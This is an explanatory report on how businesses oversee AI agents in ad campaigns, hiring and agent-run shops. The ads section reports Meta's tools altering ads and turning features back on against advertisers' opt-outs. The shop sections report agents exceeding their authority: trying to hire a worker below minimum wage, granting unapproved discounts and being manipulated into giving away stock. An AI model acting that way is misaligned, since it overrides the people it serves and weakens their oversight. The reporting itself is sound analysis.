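Nobody could approve every action of an advertising system, because even a modest campaign may enter many thousands of ad auctions a day. A business that advertises on Facebook or Google therefore sets a budget, a goal and some limits, and finds out later what the software did. At best, the marketer is "on the loop", able to monitor the software and intervene. Businesses delegated advertising in this way before language-model agents existed, but the software still counts as an agent because it spends money and alters ads by itself.

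### Seven decisions

When a small firm advertises garden benches online, somebody has to decide who should see the ads, how much to spend, what to bid for each showing, what the ads say, which pictures they use, where they appear and when to stop. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers automated tools called Advantage+ that can make most of these decisions. Google's equivalent is Performance Max, a type of campaign that runs across its search results, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other sites.

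| Decision | Advantage+ | Performance Max | What the advertiser still sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Chooses, treating the advertiser's preferences as suggestions | Does the same | Location and, on Meta, a minimum age |
| Budget | Divides it among groups of ads | Divides it among Google's services | The total |
| Bid | Sets each bid | Sets each bid | An optional target, such as a cost per sale |
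| Wording | Chooses among the supplied texts and can alter them | Combines the supplied lines and can add others | The original text, and whether to allow changes |
| Image | Chooses among the supplied images and can alter or animate them | Chooses, crops and can make a video | The original images, and whether to allow changes |
| Placement | Chooses among Meta's apps and partner sites | Chooses among Google's services and partner sites | Some exclusions |
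| Stopping | Moves money away from weaker ads | Does the same | When to pause or end the campaign |

According to Rijo's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026), a Meta campaign counts as Advantage+ only if the software controls the budget split, the audience and the placements. If the bench firm excludes Messenger from one campaign, that campaign loses the status, but excluding Messenger across the whole account doesn't have this effect. Meta told Marketing Brew (*How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation*, 2026) that it doesn't penalise advertisers for opting out of AI features. It also said that a campaign with too many manual controls may switch to "Advantage+ off", and that the software may then prompt the advertiser to turn automation back on.

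Meta had a technical reason to take over these choices. In April 2021, Apple restricted the identifiers that Meta had used to follow a person from an ad to a purchase, which made manual targeting less effective. Meta could partly make up for this by modelling data from many advertisers together, which no single advertiser could do. But it has also removed controls that still worked. In January 2025, it stopped letting advertisers exclude people by detailed interests, citing its own finding that ads performed 22% better without these exclusions.

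The marketer also knows less about why she got her results. If she chose the audience and the picture herself, she could change one at a time and see what happened. When the software changes both at once and sales rise, she may not know which change helped. Brainlabs, an advertising agency, has warned that AI-made ads can improve a brand's results while Meta keeps what is learned from them (Rijo, 2026, *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked*). The bench firm might sell more on Instagram without learning anything it could use in its catalogue.

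### How close Meta is to full automation

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has described a future in which a business enters a card number and a goal and AI does the rest. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that this could happen by the end of 2026. Most of the media buyers and marketers who spoke to Marketing Brew in April 2026 expected it to take much longer.

In June, Meta announced "end-to-end" tools for making ads, including a "brand memory" that learns a company's style from its existing ads, according to Digiday's *Meta courts agencies with expanded ad tools while AI reshapes the industry*. Hale (2026), in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, wrote that advertisers would need to provide only context and guidance. At about the same time, Clubic's *Une enseigne de sport critiquée pour une pub IA sur Instagram* reported that Meta was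 testing a system that builds a whole campaign from a product's web address and a budget.

In October, however, MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) described a studio in which marketers adjust a video's sound, length and captions themselves. In early November, Meta's image model, Muse Image, was still not available in Advantage+. By then, a firm could hand over most of the seven decisions, but these reports don't show that an ordinary advertiser could supply only a card number and a goal.

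Figures on use come mainly from companies with a commercial interest. Hawke Media, an agency, told Marketing Brew that Advantage+ accounted for 60% to 70% of its spending on Meta, mostly for audiences, placements and budgets. Clubic cites internal figures of about $60 billion a year in revenue passing through Advantage+. Neither figure measures how many advertisers let Meta alter their text and images. Hayley Owen, media director at another agency, Deutsch, had suggested letting Meta do this to clients' ads, but no client had yet agreed.

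### Ads that the advertiser did not make

In June 2026, the American outdoor retailer REI withdrew an Instagram ad that had run for a week and showed a racing bicycle with handlebars at both ends. REI said Meta had "auto-enrolled" it in an AI tool that altered a supplier's photograph, according to Thubron's *REI pulls AI-generated bike ad*. Amity Rockwell, who had posed for the original picture, complained that the software had changed her face as well as the bicycle.

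Customers of the British tights brand Snag complained about strange ads that the company had not made. Parisi (2026) reports in *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* that Meta's software had made some models thinner, replaced Black models with white women and given one woman three legs. Snag's chief executive, Brie Read, said Meta was altering 5% of ads even though she had opted out of every AI feature she could.

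Meta replied, in Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026), that it tests AI versions on a small share of ad showings and that advertisers can opt out in their account settings. Both accounts could be true if the setting for tests is separate from the settings for individual features, because an advertiser could then turn off every feature they found and still be in the tests. After Snag complained, Meta turned the tests off for it.

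Some advertisers say the settings do not stay off. The agency Formada Social found that AI features came back when it copied an ad it had already approved. Meta said it would save an advertiser's refusal for future campaigns from March 2026. But complaints continued. After the REI episode, eMarketer's *Meta's AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* quoted an executive who said bugs had turned features on for most of 15 clients. Gray (2026), in *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*, quotes a media supervisor who said Meta could add new features to ads that were already running, which advertisers could not have refused at launch.

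The changes can also affect what a company appears to offer. *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a finding by the consultant Bram Van der Hallen that Meta could take a discount from a shop's website and show it in a copy of an ad, even if the shop had turned promotions off in the original. A separate setting elsewhere in Meta's software controlled this. The claim rests on Van der Hallen's post alone. The discounts were real, but a shop may have meant an offer only for people already browsing its site.

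None of these reports gives an error rate, and they may overstate the problem, because altered ads make good news stories and agencies have a reason to criticise software that could replace them. Ashley Banks of Iced Media, an agency that works with Meta, told Parisi she had not seen other cases of AI ads going out without the advertiser's consent. But she confirmed that many features are on by default and that turning them off means unticking a lot of small menus. Many companies describe these defaults, so they are hardly in doubt. The evidence that features turn themselves back on is weaker, because a user who missed a menu would report the same thing.

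Yue's email agent ignored an instruction, but these advertisers often hadn't given one, and Meta took that as permission. This makes approval before publication much less useful, because a marketer can check and approve every word and picture in an ad and some customers will still see a version she has never seen.

### Who has to check

A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that the company's terms make advertisers responsible for reviewing what its AI produces, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*. One marketer in the article, Abigail Hogue, asked for a refund after the software garbled the text and warped the products in her Valentine's Day campaign. She said she had not received it weeks later.

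New terms that took effect on 30 October 2026 go further. Adweek read them as making advertisers "solely responsible" for anything Meta's AI features create or change, even when Meta turned those features on itself (Rijo, 2026, *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*). Earlier wording had applied to advertisers who chose to use the AI tools. Businesses accept the new terms by continuing to advertise, without having to sign them.

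Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, adds that he could not check the quoted passages against Meta's own text. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because Meta had already capped its liability and required advertisers to cover third-party claims. The article also reports that after an account update opted the online bookseller Bookshop.org into a feature, the company found an illustration in its ad that nobody there had made. The agency Exverus pulled live ads to remove similar changes.

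Holding an advertiser responsible for an altered ad is reasonable if she saw it before it ran. But if Meta can alter the ad later, she would have to keep checking it throughout the campaign. Owen compared searching for newly activated features to playing Whac-A-Mole. Advertisers can leave Meta, and Snag has looked at moving some of its spending elsewhere. But in AdExchanger's *Meta’s Slop Problem; What’s A Media Buyer To Do?*, the consultant Jessica Gleim, who has encountered these errors herself, said Meta was still the best platform because it had the best data.

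### Making ads with a person or an agent

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) examines what people do when they can watch an agent work and have the final say. In the experiment, 2,234 Americans were paired at random with another person or an AI agent, without being told which. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many good ads as it could for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could chat, edit the text, choose stock photos and generate images. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It received the state of the shared workspace every ten seconds and could then act or wait. It could do everything a person could except submit an ad.

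A separate group of 1,168 people then rated the ads on a seven-point scale. The table compares participants whose partner was an agent with those whose partner was a person.

| Measure | Result with an agent |
|---|---|
| Messages sent by each participant | 56% more |
| Share of messages about the task | 24% higher |
| Participant's own edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Share of text written by the partner | 58%, against 50% |
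| Ads per participant | 50% more |
| Rating of the text | 0.32 points higher |
| Rating of the images | 0.14 points lower |

Judging by the totals, a person with an agent made about 5.8 ads, while two people working together made between seven and eight, or about 3.8 each. The agent therefore added less output than a second person did, though it was presumably much cheaper. Human pairs also needed both partners to confirm each ad, which may have slowed them down. The experiment can't show whether the agent increased output at all, because nobody worked alone, and a person with no partner might have made just as many ads as a person with an agent.

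Ju and Aral next ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of team did about equally well on click rate, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. The margin of error for click rate runs from about 6% fewer clicks for the agent teams to about 4% more, so a large difference is unlikely.

Ju and Aral argue that this result hides a real gain, because ads with better text got more clicks and the agent teams wrote better text. They estimate the gain at about 1%, or one or two extra clicks for every 100,000 times an ad appears. The evidence for this gain is weaker than the evidence from the main comparison, because the researchers did not assign text quality at random. X's software also chose who saw each ad within its area, so an ad could do well because of its audience rather than its text.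 Ju and Aral accept that their results depend on how the platform delivers ads. The same limit applies to a marketer comparing two pictures in Advantage+.

### What people stopped doing

People with an agent mostly stopped rewriting the text themselves. They still wrote a good deal, but in the chat window, where they told the agent what they wanted. For example, one participant asks for a picture of a professional-looking person at a desk, and the agent supplies it. In another example, two human partners disagree about blue and green, give their reasons and decide to try both. People with an agent also spent a smaller share of their messages on encouragement and small talk, which matters little when the partner is a machine. Losing disagreements like the one about colours could matter more, because they give someone a chance to object.

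These participants left much of the work of producing options to the agent, but they still requested changes and chose what to submit, so they had more agency than the clerk who clicks "allow" on finished replies. But their reliance on the agent seems to have grown during the session. After a participant praised the agent's work, its share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points over the next few minutes. Praise for a human partner had no such effect.

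The agent teams' ads were also more alike, and people who delegated more wrote text that was closer to the average. Approving ads one at a time would not reveal this problem, because each might look good on its own. A firm would have to compare its ads with one another and with those of its competitors, who may be using the same model. Ju and Aral suggest that people think up ideas without AI before handing over the writing.

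The experiment took place in October 2024, and image models have improved so much since then that the gap in image quality may have closed. The participants were members of the public with no brand to protect. The researchers measured how appealing the ads were but not whether anyone noticed a false statement in the agent's text, so the experiment provides little evidence about oversight.

### Where marketing teams keep a person

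In most accounts from marketing teams, AI writes drafts and a person approves them before publication. The mortgage lender New American Funding uses agents to draft social media posts and marketing emails, and people review most of the content before it goes out, according to Digiday's *Despite the hype, agentic AI isn’t ready to take the brand controls*. Work that used to take days to write, edit and clear with the legal department can now be ready the same day. This suggests a firm can keep human review and still work much faster. Oura, a health technology company, said in 2025 that it published no AI-created content without human involvement. Some clients of the agency Go Fish Digital restrict what its agents can do or ask for extra review.

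Several of Meta's critics use AI themselves. Daniel Johnson of We Scale Startups makes AI images with outside software that follows detailed brand guidelines, and says Meta's tools consistently do worse. Curtis Howland of Misfit Marketing objects to Meta making ads "in the background", and says he would never publish an AI-generated ad without looking at it first.

Review gets harder as the number of ads grows. Meta's newer system for selecting ads favours campaigns with a wide variety of material. At The Charles Group, an agency, one client asked for 300 items, but the total grew to 1,000 once the team had planned for different kinds of customer. Checking 1,000 items at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours, and well before finishing, reviewers could develop the approval fatigue that Anthropic's testers seemed to show after 50 prompts.

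Teams seem more willing to hand over bids, audiences and placements than the ads themselves, which a person can review before they run, whereas a bid is over in a fraction of a second. Once these tasks are handed over, the buyer's job becomes checking results. Jeff Eisenfeld of the agency Media by Mother thinks an agent would lack the context to tell whether a sudden jump in performance meant that an ad worked very well or that the measurement broke. Hawke Media says that Advantage+ tends to steer ads towards low-quality placements, which a buyer looking only at total results might miss. AdExchanger asks where junior buyers will learn to notice such things if agents do the work that trained their seniors.

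This evidence comes from interviews with a few firms, most of which spoke to the trade press because they had a view on the subject. The interviews show that having a person review material before publication is workable, but not how common it is.

### Control by outcome targets

A marketer who makes full use of Advantage+ or Performance Max gives up most choices about method but still chooses what result to ask for. The bench firm, for example, might tell the software to spend $1,000 and pay no more than about $10 per sale. Marketers disagree about whether this gives them less control than before or a different kind of control.

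There is a good case that it is a different kind of control. The owner still decides what a sale is worth to the firm, which matters more than whether to bid 40 or 45 cents for a space on Instagram. Her old choices may also have given her less control than she thought. If she aimed the ads at women over 40 who liked gardening, she was guessing who bought benches, and the software can test that guess against far more data. Business owners have long hired agencies on similar terms without feeling that they had lost control of their advertising. When Meta introduced automated shopping campaigns in 2022, it reported that they cut the cost per purchase by 12% in 15 tests. Meta ran those tests to promote the product, but a firm can watch its own costs and stop paying if they rise.

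It is arguably less control, because the target leaves out things the firm cares about. Even if Snag's altered ads had sold more tights, Read would still have objected to software that made her models thinner. An agent can also meet a target dishonestly, a problem that also arises in bargaining. The firm can forbid some of this in advance, but only if it anticipates the problem and the platform provides a setting for it.

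A target also gives the advertiser little control if the number is misleading. Suppose the software spends the $1,000 and reports 100 sales, at $10 each. If 80 of those buyers already knew the firm and would have bought a bench anyway, the ads produced only 20 extra sales, at $50 each. The software has met its target by finding people who were about to buy, and the platform that sold the ads also counted the sales. Advertisers could previously limit this by capping the share of an Advantage+ shopping budget that went to existing customers. According to Rijo, Meta's new campaign structure has no equivalent cap.

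The firm can better estimate the ads' effect on sales by withholding them from a random group of people, or from some towns, and comparing sales. It loses some sales this way if the ads work, and a small firm may have too few customers for a clear result. But with a reliable figure and limits that the platform follows, the owner would arguably have more say over her advertising than when she picked audiences by hand. At present the limits are less reliable than the figure. She can tell Meta not to alter her pictures, but if the agencies' complaints are right, her refusal may not cover the next feature Meta adds.

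## Hiring: recruiters and AI recommendations

In hiring, unlike in advertising, a person usually still makes the formal decision, even when software finds, scores or interviews the applicants. Hiring is therefore a good test of whether someone who makes the final decision also controls the outcome.

### Where software acts

If the purchasing clerk's firm wants a second clerk, it looks for candidates (sourcing), discards those who seem unsuitable (screening), interviews some of the rest, ranks them and makes an offer. Software can now take part in every step before the offer. Workday, which many large employers use to manage staff and recruitment, has tools that search an employer's past applicants for people who might suit a new job, compare the skills in a résumé with those in the advertisement, and score how well an application fits. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a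 review of research on such systems, also covers drafting messages to candidates, writing interview questions and summarising transcripts. Some employers have replaced live interviews with recorded answers that AI scores, a change that Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) study in *A Brave New World of Hiring*.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024. But human review can be minimal. A recruiter with 300 applications may read only the 20 that software ranks highest and choose whom to interview from those.

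### An AI interviewer and a human judge

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI conducted job interviews but people decided whom to hire. The researchers' partner, PSG Global Solutions, recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 of them eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a group that could choose between the two.

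The AI agent interviewed applicants by phone and told them at the start that it was an AI. It used the same guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed each interview, whether conducted by the AI or a recruiter, alongside the test results and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
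|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applications, AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people still in the job after a month. But 48% of the PSG recruiters surveyed predicted that applicants interviewed by AI would be less likely to stay, and only 13% predicted the opposite.

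The AI agent covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters. In the interviews for which Jabarian and Henkel had transcripts, the AI agent ended about 7% early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough, while recruiters ended about a quarter of theirs early for that reason. Some recruiters were therefore rejecting applicants during the interview, while the AI agent left more of these decisions for later.

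Recruiters judged the interviews they had conducted, whereas a recruiter who had not taken part judged each AI interview. The extra offers could therefore come from better interviews or from more lenient judges. But leniency alone should have let in weaker candidates, and among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI group were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of the human group. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

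A month is a short test, and the jobs were entry-level with a standard interview. Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* After the study ended, he took an unpaid advisory position at PSG, which had no part in the analysis.

The AI agent gathered information but made no recommendation for the recruiters to agree with. When the AI had done the interview, recruiters gave less weight to interview scores and more to the language test than when they had interviewed the applicants themselves. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that they also took about twice as long to review the AI interviews as the human ones. Some of that time presumably went on catching up with conversations they had not heard, but it does not suggest that they had stopped paying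 attention. This is consistent with Parasuraman and colleagues' prediction about machines that only collect information.

These recruiters also still interviewed candidates themselves, which is probably how they learned to judge an interview. If PSG automated every interview, its next recruiters would lack that practice. Bainbridge warned of the same problem for operators in automated plants.

PSG also rejected online applicants automatically, before any interview, if its software scored the amount of detail in their applications below a threshold.

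### Following a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues tested how people choose job candidates when software gives them racially biased recommendations. They recruited American adults online and asked them to choose three of five applicants to interview; 528 gave usable answers. Four of the applicants were men with equally good résumés. Two of these men were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Participants could infer the men's race from their names and the clubs they belonged to. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified.

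Participants reviewed four sets of résumés and had four minutes for each set. The first set came without recommendations. The other three came with simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced in one set, moderately biased in another and extremely biased in the remaining one. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked similar résumés. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager.

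| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | Equal treatment | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Only white applicants recommended | 100% | 90% |
| No white applicants recommended | 0% | 9% |

The results for low-paid jobs were similar at the extremes (85% and 14%). The 90% figure is slightly higher than the share of people who followed the AI, because participants favoured white applicants about half the time anyway. Assuming everyone either followed the extreme recommendations or chose as they would have without them, about 81% followed them, whichever group the AI favoured.

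This is not quite automation bias, because the four résumés were equally good and no single choice among them was a mistake. A sensible person might use a recommendation to break a tie. The harm comes from many such decisions together, when applicants of one race win nearly every tie. The result matters in practice because recruiters often choose between similar candidates, but it does not show that people would pick a clearly worse applicant on software's recommendation.

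The participants were also not professional recruiters, and some were not reading closely. They chose the unqualified applicant in 15% of the sets, and the researchers excluded those sets. Participants with more hiring experience did not respond differently to the recommendations, but everyone was doing a short paid task with nothing at stake.

### Professionals with fair and unfair advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with professionals, run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, and made hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. Some received advice from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system designed to be fair.

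Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals were equally likely to follow either system. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but not nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Centre that ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Even a careful recruiter may be unable to detect discrimination if she sees one application at a time, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions. If an AI system advises against a Romanian engineer in Milan, the recruiter can't tell whether nationality made the difference unless she also sees how the system treated Italians with similar résumés. Reading each file more carefully would not help much. Someone would have to audit the system by comparing its advice across groups.

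The professionals' choices also reflected their own preferences about as much with AI as without it. This is evidence against the claim, which Wilson and colleagues come close to making, that AI advice generally takes away people's agency. Recruiters' agency isn't necessarily good for applicants, though, because a recruiter who overrules a biased system may replace its bias with her own.

### Better software, less effort

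Before language-model agents were common, Dell'Acqua argued in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that good software can make people worse at reviewing its output. His formal model assumes that paying attention takes effort. As a system improves, checking it brings less benefit, so people check less, and the person and system together can perform worse than they would with a poorer system.

Suppose one system judges 80 of 100 applicants correctly, and an attentive recruiter corrects 12 of its 20 mistakes. Together they get 92 right. A better system judges 90 correctly, but the recruiter has relaxed and corrects only one of its ten mistakes, so together they get 91 right. But a system that got 95 right would outperform both pairs even if nobody checked it. The firm would then get better decisions, but the recruiter would no longer provide a safeguard.

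To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 résumés, and gave a random subset of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm. The data came from an international test of adult skills (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*), so Dell'Acqua could compare the recruiters' judgments with real scores.

Recruiters with the better system made worse judgments than those with the poorer one, according to a summary by Big Think. They spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with the poorer system stayed more alert and got better at working with it. Because the task had right answers, this is stronger evidence of automation bias than the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. However, it covers only one narrow judgment. A résumé may also contain little evidence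 of someone's mathematical ability, so recruiters have good reason to rely on an algorithm.

### Why agreeing is easier

The timing of the recommendations probably explains part of these results. Wilson's participants saw them alongside the résumés, before forming their own judgments, so they may have anchored their judgments to the recommendations, as Endsley describes.

Disagreeing with a recommendation also takes more work than agreeing, because the recruiter has to read the résumé closely enough to find something wrong with it. Wilson's participants had less than a minute for each résumé. At a real firm, a recruiter who hires the top-ranked applicant can point to the score if the person performs badly, but one who hires the seventh-ranked applicant may have to explain the choice to a manager.

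Trust does not seem to be the only reason people followed the AI's recommendations. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white applicants for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones. The exact figure is uncertain because the analysis was exploratory and participants gave their ratings after the task. But the size of the change suggests that a low opinion of the software does little to protect people from its influence.

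### What reduced the effect

Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing applicants. People taking this test sort words and pictures as quickly as they can, and differences in their speed indicate how strongly they associate, for example, white people with high status. Taking the test first made people up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that including such tests in hiring training may help.

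The evidence for this is thin. None of the comparisons between specific groups was statistically significant. The overall change did not clearly depend on what the AI recommended, so the test may have changed whom people preferred without making them less likely to follow the AI. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, said she did not want to place all the responsibility on users and that the people who build these systems also need to reduce bias.

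Noticing the bias may help more. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. In Wilson and colleagues' own study, participants who considered the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 percentage points on average when extreme recommendations matched racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when the recommendations reversed them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar bias more easily than an unfamiliar one. If so, training recruiters to spot well-known stereotypes could leave them open to other errors.

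Participants' hiring experience, knowledge of AI in recruitment and own racial associations did not help predict how they responded to recommendations, though employers might count on these factors. Improving the advice worked better in the European experiment, at least for gender, but this depends on the system's designer rather than the reviewer. Wilson and colleagues did not test hiding the recommendation until people had made their own choice, which would address anchoring more directly.

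### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit now depends partly on who makes the decision when software screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says companies using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, and he concluded that no person had read his application. The timing is weak evidence for his conclusion. A recruiter could have decided earlier and left the software to send the email, or the employer could have set a simple rule, such as a required qualification, that involves no AI.

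In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. The main claim is disparate impact, meaning that the tools disadvantaged applicants because of characteristics such as race, age or disability, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday denies this and says its technology considers only qualifications.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent. An agent in law is someone who acts on another's behalf, so the theory does not depend on whether the software is an AI agent. Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency but could count as an employer in this case, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. She did not find that Workday had rejected anyone or that its tools discriminated.

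Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit Filed By Older* (2026) reported that Lin also let most of the expanded claims go ahead on 22 June 2026. These include claims under California law by people who live and applied for jobs in other states. The applicants had argued that the scoring and rejection decisions came from Workday's operations in California.

The current dispute is about whether the applicants can sue as a group. In September 2026 they asked Lin to certify a class action that could include millions of people. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, they argue that Workday applied the same screening logic for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether the tools discriminate.

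Workday opposed the request on 10 November. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, the company says the applicants have not shown that it made hiring decisions for its customers. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday also argues that each customer sets up the software differently, employers make their own decisions, and nobody has shown that its tools evaluated most of the applications. Workday says most customers never used the tool that compares skills.

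Workday also asked Lin to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. She had not ruled on that request by mid-November and plans to hold a hearing on the class action in March 2027.

Workday told ITPro that its customers keep "full control of their hiring process". That could be true in one sense and misleading in another. Suppose software scores 300 applicants using a method Workday designed, an employer sets a cut-off, and a recruiter reads the 20 applications above it and picks from them. Nobody has considered the other 280 applicants individually. The employer controls the process roughly as an advertiser controls a campaign by setting a budget and a target.

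The experiments make it harder to argue that a recruiter's final choice removes the software's influence, since most of Wilson's participants followed extreme recommendations even though they were free to ignore them. None of the experiments tested Workday's software, so they are not evidence that its tools are biased. The software's influence could also differ between employers. A firm that rejects everyone below a cut-off score gives the software more of the decision than one whose recruiters open every application before seeing the score.

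To determine who decided to reject an applicant, a court would need to know which tools the employer had turned on, what score the recruiter saw, and whether she opened the application before the rejection went out. Applicants normally can't see any of this. Experts cited by Boursorama think there have been few such lawsuits partly because many applicants don't know that employers use AI.

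## Buying, selling and bargaining by agent

An agent that trades on someone's behalf may set a price, grant a discount or close a deal without anyone approving it, whereas a recruiter normally signs off on each job offer. Each of these decisions is small, and a person who had to approve them all would save little time by delegating. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests agents by putting them in charge of real businesses.

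### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an agent that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was instructed to make a profit. It decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer its customers, Anthropic employees who wrote to it on Slack. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

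The shop lost money, though Anthropic charts the fall in its value without stating a total. The steepest drop came when the agent bought many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others then wanted one too, and the agent quoted prices without checking the cost. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. Nearly every customer was staff, and when an employee questioned the 25% staff discount, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it offered them again within days. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online.

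Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the second phase went much better and that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The agent ran on newer models, kept customer records and could always see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and considers this one of the most effective changes. But the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same period, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

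Anthropic also added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, to supervise the first, which needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared the same weaknesses. The automated check in Claude Code did much better, perhaps because a destructive command is easier to recognise than an overgenerous refund.

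### What staff had to put right

People still had to correct the agents in the second phase. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's legal minimum. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee called Mihir was now chief executive, and the project's overseers had to reverse the change.

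Other employees in the conversation caught the first two mistakes. A purchasing clerk's agent would probably deal with each supplier privately, so no colleague would be there to notice an illegal contract.

These customers were also testing the agent for fun. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal journalists test it, and they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The losses could have been worse if the agent had controlled its own spending. In the second phase, Anthropic gave the agent no means of payment so that a person had to make every purchase.

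### From a fridge to a shop with employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a corporate credit card and responsibility for two human employees. It chooses the goods, sets prices and plans shifts.

After five months, about $60,000 of the money was left and the shop had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). That implies it spent about $60,000. Rent of $7,500 a month would account for $37,500 of that, and etailment puts the cost of the AI at $20,000. The remaining $2,500 could not pay two full-time workers and stock a shop, so Andon Labs is probably covering some costs from elsewhere and losing more than these figures show.

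Lukas Petersson, one of the founders of Andon Labs, told Fortune that the company's agents run businesses without a single human decision-maker, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In the shop's first dismissal, however, people raised the question and made the final decision. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) describes a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the agent, had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Eventually Andon Labs prompted Luna to look for its policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

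Etailment reports that Andon Labs has also stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour rules unless the employees watched for breaches themselves. The workers are formally employed by Andon Labs and have guaranteed pay, two safeguards that an ordinary employer might not offer. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. That is a good reason to distrust claims of full autonomy, but a weaker reason to doubt the reported mistakes, which the company itself publicises.

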